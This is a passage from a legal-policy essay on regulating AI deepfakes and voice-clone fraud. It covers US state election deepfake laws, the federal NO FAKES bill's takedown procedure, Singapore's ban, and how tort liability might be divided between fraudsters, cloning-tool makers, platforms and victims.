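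Minnesota can still argue that its deepfake law is easier to defend. The voting dispute was partly about how to interpret the state's constitution, whereas whether a person said what a fake video shows is a plain question of fact. The judges also pointed out that the state had contact details for everyone under supervision and could tell them the truth, but the state has no such list of people who have seen a viral video.

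The August decision also casts doubt on Mendez's suggestion that California might lawfully limit its ban to demonstrable falsehoods about matters such as the time and place of voting. Minnesota's law on false voting information expressly covered those subjects, along with voter eligibility, but the court still found that the state could not apply it to this group.

### The 2026 elections

Congress had passed no rules on AI in election campaigns by the 2026 midterms, and the states had reached no consensus, according to Shapanka in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*. In Montana, an attempt to enforce the state's new deepfake law against a political action committee, a group that raises and spends campaign money, failed before election day. Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee in September on First Amendment grounds, Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake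 election law violates First Amendment*.

The Montana law was milder than a ban, because it only required disclaimers on negative political advertisements containing AI-generated material. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that a judge found the law probably invalid, so the state may get another chance to defend it. Like California's law, Montana's treated attacks on candidates more harshly than praise. Requiring the same label on every AI-generated political advertisement would avoid this unequal treatment, but it would still compel people to add words to their own speech.

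### Satire under the NO FAKES bill

The federal NO FAKES bill would give people a right over replicas of themselves, whether or not the replicas deceived anyone. The cardiologist could claim $5,000 from the activist without proving that the endorsement hurt her reputation. Because the right is so broad, the bill's exceptions would determine how much political speech remains lawful.

The U.S. Senate text allows a news broadcast to use a replica that is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it. A documentary or biographical work may use one, even if some scenes are fictional, unless it gives the false impression that the person took part. Other exceptions cover fleeting uses and "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody" that is consistent with the public interest. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

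Kohls's video would probably count as parody. Under the bill, a disclaimer is no defence, so his label wouldn't be enough on its own, but it would be good evidence that he was joking. However, the phrases "bona fide" and "public interest" could lead a judge to consider whether a joke was sincere or worthwhile, and satirists can't be sure before they publish what the judge would decide.

The procedure could matter more than the exceptions. Suppose a satirist posts a video ten days before an election, the politician it mocks sends the platform a notice the same day, and the platform takes the video down. The satirist's notarised counter-notice must explain which exception applies, give an address and telephone number, and include consent to be sued in federal court. If the platform decides to restore the video, it has to send the politician a copy of the counter-notice. Even if the satirist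 files the counter-notice on the first day, the 14-day wait keeps the video down until at least four days after the vote, and the platform is free never to restore it.

Platforms would have little reason to side with the satirist, because the bill sets no penalty for removing a lawful replica. It sets lower damages for a platform that reasonably believed the material wasn't a replica, but this doesn't help with parody. A platform looking at Kohls's video would know it was a replica and would be unsure only whether an exception applied.

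The main safeguard is the bill's penalty for false notices, which also applies to people who send a notice without considering in good faith whether an exception covers the material. This protection is stronger than that in American copyright law, which sets no fixed sum for false takedown notices. But the satirist would have to sue to collect the penalty, and it also applies to false counter-notices, so it might deter someone with a weak but honest argument from filing one.

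The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote, but Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that committee members Ted Cruz, Mike Lee, Eric Schmitt and Alex Padilla raised concerns about these questions. Lee feared that the bill might "inadvertently chill free speech", while Padilla thought it much improved but wanted its duties better tailored to different services. The free-speech group FIRE has opposed earlier versions as a threat to commentary about public figures.

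Chris Coons, the bill's main sponsor, called it a "real compromise" and said that all Americans should be able to decide how their voice and likeness are used. Supporters can point to the bill's exceptions, its counter-notice system, and the support of TikTok and YouTube, which would have to do much of the removal. The companies' support is weaker evidence than it looks, since large companies can afford staff to handle notices and may prefer one federal rule to many state ones.

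### Do takedown systems remove lawful material?

NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Roll Call that the bill would give platforms a financial incentive to remove lawful material. The best evidence for this prediction comes from copyright, where American platforms have used notice and takedown since 1998. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a sample drawn from 108 million requests, most of them automated notices to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that plainly didn't match the copyrighted work. Nearly 30% were questionable in some way, although that figure includes notices with technical faults that may have identified real infringement.

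Figures from YouTube also support this. In the first half of 2021, its automated copyright system made about 722 million claims against videos. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them but won about 60% of those disputes, or more than two million mistaken or abandoned claims. The true number of errors could be much higher, because many people don't bother to object. However, most of the claims redirected a video's advertising income instead of removing the video.

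There is a real risk that platforms would remove lawful replicas, but nobody yet knows how often this would happen, and neither set of figures shows it. Software is much worse at recognising a joke than at matching a song to a recording, and politicians have more reason to suppress satire than record companies do. But the bill's penalty for false notices may discourage some of the careless complaints that are common in copyright.

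### A stricter approach in Singapore

Many other countries have fewer constitutional limits on such laws. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counts 71 new laws and policies on false or harmful online information worldwide in 2025, up from 11 in 2016. Older measures often banned "false information" in general, while newer ones increasingly address specific harms such as deepfakes and election interference. Courts have sometimes intervened. In India and Mongolia, judges struck down measures that let authorities decide what was true.

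Singapore passed a law in 2024 that bans realistic fakes of candidates in online election advertising from the day the government formally calls an election until the polls close. The ban covers digitally made or altered material that shows a candidate saying or doing something they didn't, if some members of the public would reasonably believe it. An election official can order people and platforms to remove the material. A social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million, and individuals face up to a year in prison.

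The law avoids two of the faults that Mendez found in California's. It covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, and it doesn't let every viewer sue. It can also take effect during a short campaign, when a lawsuit for damages would be too slow. But it lets a public official decide what voters may see, at the point when a wrong decision does the most harm. A labelled parody like Kohls's would be safe only if the label and the joke were obvious enough that viewers wouldn't reasonably believe it.

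## Who can prevent the harm at least cost, and how liability might be divided

In most of the law on replica fraud, liability depends on who lied, who was careless or who ordered the payment. In the 1960s Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, argued instead that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. Economists call that party the least-cost avoider.

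Calabresi's aim was to keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible, rather than to prevent every accident. *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a 5 mph speed limit, which would save many lives but cause food to spoil and ambulances to arrive late. A company that has to pay for the accidents it could have prevented will buy any precaution that saves more in damages than it costs.

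The least-cost avoider in replica fraud is the fraudster, who can prevent the whole loss at no cost by not committing the fraud. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) makes this point about people who upload sexual deepfakes. Because victims can rarely find such people or collect from them, the practical question is who else can prevent the harm at the least cost.

### From Amazon to Meta

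Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, has applied Calabresi's idea to companies that act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers. *Holding Amazon Liable as a Seller of Defective Goods* (2020) discusses the case of Heather Oberdorf, who bought a dog collar from an outside seller on Amazon and was blinded in one eye by the retractable leash attached to it. Sharkey argues that Amazon is the cheapest cost avoider in such cases because it screens sellers, receives complaints and can remove a dangerous product, while the seller is often impossible to trace.

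Courts have disagreed over whether Amazon is liable for defective products sold through its site. In 2019 a federal appeals court became the first to let a customer pursue Amazon under strict product liability, but it later withdrew the decision, and Amazon settled before Pennsylvania's highest court could rule. In 2020 a California appeals court ruled against Amazon over an exploding laptop battery, while Ohio's supreme court ruled in Amazon's favour in another case.

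Schiffrin and Stiglitz rely on Sharkey's work when they argue in The Point that Meta should pay for deepfake investment scams. Their reasoning works well for an advertisement that runs for days while complaints accumulate. It works less well for the single call to the clerk, because the telephone carrier had received no complaint about it and should not have been listening in. An intermediary may be easy to find and sue even though it had no cheap way to prevent the loss.

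Spier and Van Loo also distinguish a platform's users from "involuntary bystanders", whom it can harm even if they never use it. They think the case for liability is strongest for bystanders, because a platform loses no customers by ignoring them. They are writing about platforms, but a defrauded company is likewise a bystander to the maker of the cloning tool, since it never bought the tool. Most people who see a fake advertisement on Facebook are Meta's own users, so Meta has some commercial reason to protect them. Spier and Van Loo doubt that this is enough, because users know little about the risks and many find it hard to leave.

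The evidence that liability makes companies more careful is mixed. A study of many industries by the law professor George Priest, which Spier and Van Loo discuss, found no connection between the growth of product liability lawsuits and accident rates. But regulation and other influences were changing at the same time, so the study can't rule out an effect.

Copyright offers more encouraging evidence. American platforms keep their protection from copyright liability only if they act on valid notices. According to Spier and Van Loo, YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99% of them automated. Platforms will evidently build elaborate systems when their legal protection depends on it, though a new fake endorsement is harder to detect than a copied song.

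### Why the ability to prevent harm may not be enough

Goldberg and Zipursky reject Sharkey's approach in *Thoroughly Modern Tort Theory* (2021). They argue that tort law gives people redress for wrongs, and that someone who could have prevented a harm cheaply has not necessarily committed a wrong. Their example is a therapist who uses controversial methods to recover a patient's memories of childhood abuse. The patient accuses her father, who is innocent, and his life is ruined. The therapist could have prevented this at the least cost, but most state appeals courts that have considered such cases have held that the therapist owes the father no duty of care. Goldberg and Zipursky agree, because the therapist owes loyalty to the patient. A bank can make a similar argument based on its duty to carry out a customer's orders.

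The law on rescue raises the same difficulty. A passer-by who could easily save a drowning stranger by throwing a rope generally has no duty to do so under the common law. Critics of the economic theory, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say it can't explain why the law distinguishes between creating a danger and failing to remove one.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *What Is a Tort?*, takes a middle position. He agrees with Goldberg and Zipursky that tort law reflects ordinary morality, but denies that the defendant must have mistreated the claimant. Being morally responsible for damage that infringed the claimant's rights can be enough. On this view, a maker might owe the defrauded company compensation without having wronged it. The company would still have to show that it had a right against this kind of injury, which is uncertain when the only loss is money.

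These theories differ less on the maker's liability than on the bank's. A maker that leaves out a cheap and effective consent check has arguably been careless towards the people its tool endangers, so there is a wrong to redress. A bank that followed a valid order can more plausibly say it did nothing wrong. But a legislature can still require it to refund the customer, as Britain's compulsory scheme does, without calling it a wrongdoer. The objection therefore limits what judges should do with existing tort law more than what legislatures can do by statute.

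### The cost and benefit of a consent check

Negligence law already contains a version of the economic argument. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an unattended barge broke loose, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone aboard. According to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998), Hand's opinion was the first to use explicit cost-benefit analysis in assigning tort liability. Under his formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Since few precautions prevent all the harm, it makes sense to compare the burden with only the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

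Suppose customers of a cloning service copy 1,000,000 voices a year, and a consent check costs $0.50 per voice, or $500,000. Thieves misuse one voice in 10,000, and each of the 100 resulting frauds costs its victim $20,000, for a total harm of $2 million. If the check prevents 40% of that harm, it saves $800,000, which is more than it costs, and the service's maker is negligent for omitting it.

The burden should include the cost to lawful customers. If the check drove away one customer in 20, and each of those 50,000 people lost $10 worth of benefit, the burden would rise by another $500,000. At $1 million, the check would cost more than it saved. (These figures, like the others in the example, are invented.)

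The result also depends on how many of the thieves blocked by the check switch to a tool without one. If most do, the check might prevent only 10% of the harm overall. It would then save $200,000, which is less than it costs even with no burden on lawful customers, so the maker wouldn't be negligent for leaving it out. The check breaks even if it prevents 25% of the harm.

Fraud through the maker's tool falls by 40% in both of these cases, so its own records would look the same. If the maker were strictly liable for all fraud through its tool, it would save $800,000 in damages either way, so it would install the check even if the check mostly sent thieves to a competitor.

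A check that isn't worthwhile for one maker could still be worthwhile if every commercial service had one, because thieves would then have to run an open model, and some would give up. If this raised the harm prevented from 10% to 30%, the saving would be $600,000 for every million voices, which again exceeds the cost. This is a reason to prefer a rule for the whole industry over lawsuits against one maker at a time.

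### How readily offenders switch

There seems to be no published measurement of how many fraudsters change tools when one cloning service adds a check. The closest evidence is a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, cited by Sharkey, that found 157 items on Amazon that the company said it had banned. Within two weeks after Amazon removed or altered the first problem listings, at least 130 items with the same violations had reappeared, some from the same sellers under new listings. Those sellers were returning to one marketplace rather than switching to another, so the finding is a better guide to what happens when a platform deletes an advertisement without identifying the advertiser.

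Switching between cloning tools should be easy, since most of the services that Consumer Reports tested relied on the user's word and open models have no check. Even so, the 40% and the 10% in the example are both guesses, and a real court's estimates might be little better.

A claimant normally has to prove that a missing precaution was worth taking, so this lack of evidence favours makers. On a related question, Spier and Van Loo suggest requiring platforms to prove that consumers could have protected themselves. Shifting the burden of proof might also suit consent checks, because makers know how many clones their checks reject and could publish the numbers.

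### Carriers, banks and employers

American carriers have had to attach digital signatures to many internet-based calls since 2021. The signature includes a rating of how confident the carrier is that the caller has the right to use the number shown. Lingo gave the fake Biden calls the highest rating, although the number belonged to somebody else, so the system's reliability depends on the carrier's own checks. The signature also covers only the number, so a thief who clones a finance chief's voice and calls from an ordinary prepaid phone can get a valid one.

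The best measured results come from British banks under the refund scheme, but those results include every kind of deception, and nobody has estimated how many of the scams avoided would have used a replica.

For large business payments, the employer may be able to prevent fraud at the least cost. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and wanted help with a confidential deal. The executive asked the caller which book Vigna had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. The question cost nothing, though one success doesn't show how often such questions work.

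Suppose the company in the invented case makes 200 large payments to new accounts each year, and calling back to confirm each one takes $5 worth of staff time. The call-back rule then costs $1,000 a year. If a cloned call that would cost the company $340,000 comes once a century, the expected loss is $3,400 a year. A rule that stops nine in ten such calls saves $3,060 of that. The company spends about 33 cents for each dollar of loss it prevents, compared with 63 cents for the maker's consent check at its more effective level.

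On these numbers, the victim can prevent the harm at lower cost than the maker can, which gives the maker an argument for reducing the damages. The difference in cost doesn't excuse the maker, because both precautions can be worth taking and the maker's check also protects people without an accounts department.

### Dividing the $340,000

Suppose the company sues the maker for negligence and overcomes the obstacles to recovering a purely financial loss. The jury finds the maker careless for leaving out a consent check, and the company careless for not requiring the clerk to ring back. It assigns 60% of the fault to the caller, 25% to the maker and 15% to the company. Under comparative fault, a claimant's own share reduces what it can recover, so the company bears $51,000 itself and can claim the other $289,000. In most states, it would recover nothing if its share reached a cut-off set at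 or just above 50%.

If the police find the caller and the caller can pay, the caller's share is $204,000 and the maker's is $85,000. If nobody finds the caller, the result depends on the state.

Under joint and several liability, each defendant is liable for the whole recoverable amount, so the company can collect all $289,000 from the maker. The maker then has a right of contribution, which lets a defendant who has paid more than its share recover the excess from the others. Here the maker would have to recover $204,000 from the caller, whom nobody can find. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the company bears the loss of the caller's $204,000.

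The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute from 1977, compromises by dividing any uncollectible share among the remaining parties, including a claimant at fault, in proportion to their percentages of fault. The maker would bear 25/40 of the caller's $204,000 share and the company 15/40.

| Rule, if nobody finds the caller | Maker pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $289,000 | $51,000 |
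| Several liability | $85,000 | $255,000 |
| Redistribution of the caller's share | $212,500 | $127,500 |

States also differ on whether a jury may assign fault to someone it can't identify. Where it may not, the outcome matches the last row if the jury keeps the same ratio of fault between the maker and the company.

Many states have restricted joint and several liability since the 1980s, largely because it can make a defendant with a small share of the fault pay for nearly everything. In replica fraud, several liability can let a careless maker pay too little, because a jury will naturally blame the thief far more, and the maker's share shrinks as the thief looks worse. If the jury put 95% of the fault on the caller and 5% on the maker, the maker would owe $17,000. The Restatement (Third) of Torts therefore recommends an exception for defendants who negligently failed to protect someone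 from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong. They are also liable for the deliberate wrongdoer's share. Under that rule, the maker in the main example would owe $289,000 even in a state that otherwise uses several liability.

The choice of rule also affects whether the maker installs the check. *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* describes the problem that arises when the law sets the standard of care by the full expected harm but makes the careless party pay for only half of it. In the example of the million cloned voices, a $500,000 check would prevent $800,000 of harm. If juries always divided fault as they did here, a maker without the check would owe 85% of that harm, or $680,000, under joint and several liability, so buying the check would be cheaper. Under several liability it would owe 25%, or $200,000, so it would save money by leaving the check out and paying the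 damages.

### Protection for platforms that take precautions

Percentages come after an expensive lawsuit. Some reformers would instead set out in advance what a company has to do to avoid liability.

*Reimagining U.S. Tort Law for Deepfake Harms* (Peng and Lee, 2025) draws on the law of China and Singapore to propose that platforms keep Section 230 protection only if they take reasonable precautions, such as using detection tools, labelling manipulated material, answering credible complaints promptly and reporting on their work. If harm was foreseeable, a court could treat a failure to take these precautions as a breach of duty. The duty would increase with the platform's role in spreading the harm, but it would not amount to strict liability.

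China shows that a government can impose such duties widely. Its rules require platforms to verify users' real names and remove unlawful material after a notice or an official order. Rules from March 2025 also require a visible or audible label on AI-generated content and a machine-readable one in the file. Peng and Lee acknowledge that platforms respond by removing material broadly, which may discourage lawful expression, and that officials often order removals without review by a judge. An American court would probably not accept that part of the model.

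Singapore has relied mainly on officials who can order corrections and removals. This remedy is fast but does not compensate victims. Peng and Lee describe plans to let victims sue over impersonation and deepfakes, and Parliament passed a law along those lines in November 2025.

The proposal would do little for the defrauded company, because Peng and Lee focus on the dignity and identity of the person copied and leave the deceived person's financial loss to fraud law. A condition on Section 230 also couldn't affect a private phone call that no platform carried. It would help most with fake advertisements, because victims would no longer have to argue over whether Meta's software helped to write them. Deciding what counts as reasonable would be hard, since a small forum can't afford Meta's detection software and a rule written around today's detectors could soon be out of date.

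### Compensation funds and public enforcement

A compensation fund would pay victims without a trial over fault. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, under which AI companies would pay fixed benefits for physical injuries. The scheme wouldn't cover losses from AI financial advice, because a market fall can hit everyone at once and no insurer could cover the combined losses.

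Fraud committed through AI replicas doesn't fit fully into either category. Most thefts, like car accidents, happen independently of one another, so an insurer could spread the risk. But Logue's argument also depends on consumers having little incentive to protect themselves, and a business that could call back before sending $400,000 has more incentive than that. The case for a fund is therefore stronger for a grandparent who pays a fake bail demand than for the business.

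In the example with a million voices, a levy of $2 per clone would cover the entire $2 million of harm, before administrative costs. But if every maker paid the same levy, no maker would save money by adding a consent check. A levy that rose with the amount of fraud committed using each maker's tool would restore that incentive, but the fund would have to work out which tool produced each clone, and victims without a recording could rarely help. Makers of free open models would have no sales to tax. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability in general can leave the people it protects worse off if it raises the cost of insuring them by more than the added safety is worth.

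In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue that no single rule will suit every kind of AI harm. They expect a mix of negligence, product liability, strict liability and special statutes. For deepfakes, Kadri and West suggest combining private suits against the companies that enable them with civil enforcement by the state.

Public enforcement can deal with two problems that defeat private suits. An agency can require the same check from every commercial maker, so that thieves gain less by switching tools, and it can penalise a company for leaving the check out without tracing any particular theft to its tool. Public enforcement is weaker at compensating victims. None of the money from Lingo's settlement with the FCC went to the voters who received the fake Biden call. The FTC can ask a court to order refunds when someone breaks one of its rules, but the money has to come from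 the rule-breaker. Under a rule that covers only impostors, victims could get refunds only if the thief were found. The FTC's 2024 proposal to cover suppliers as well would have given the agency a defendant it could find.
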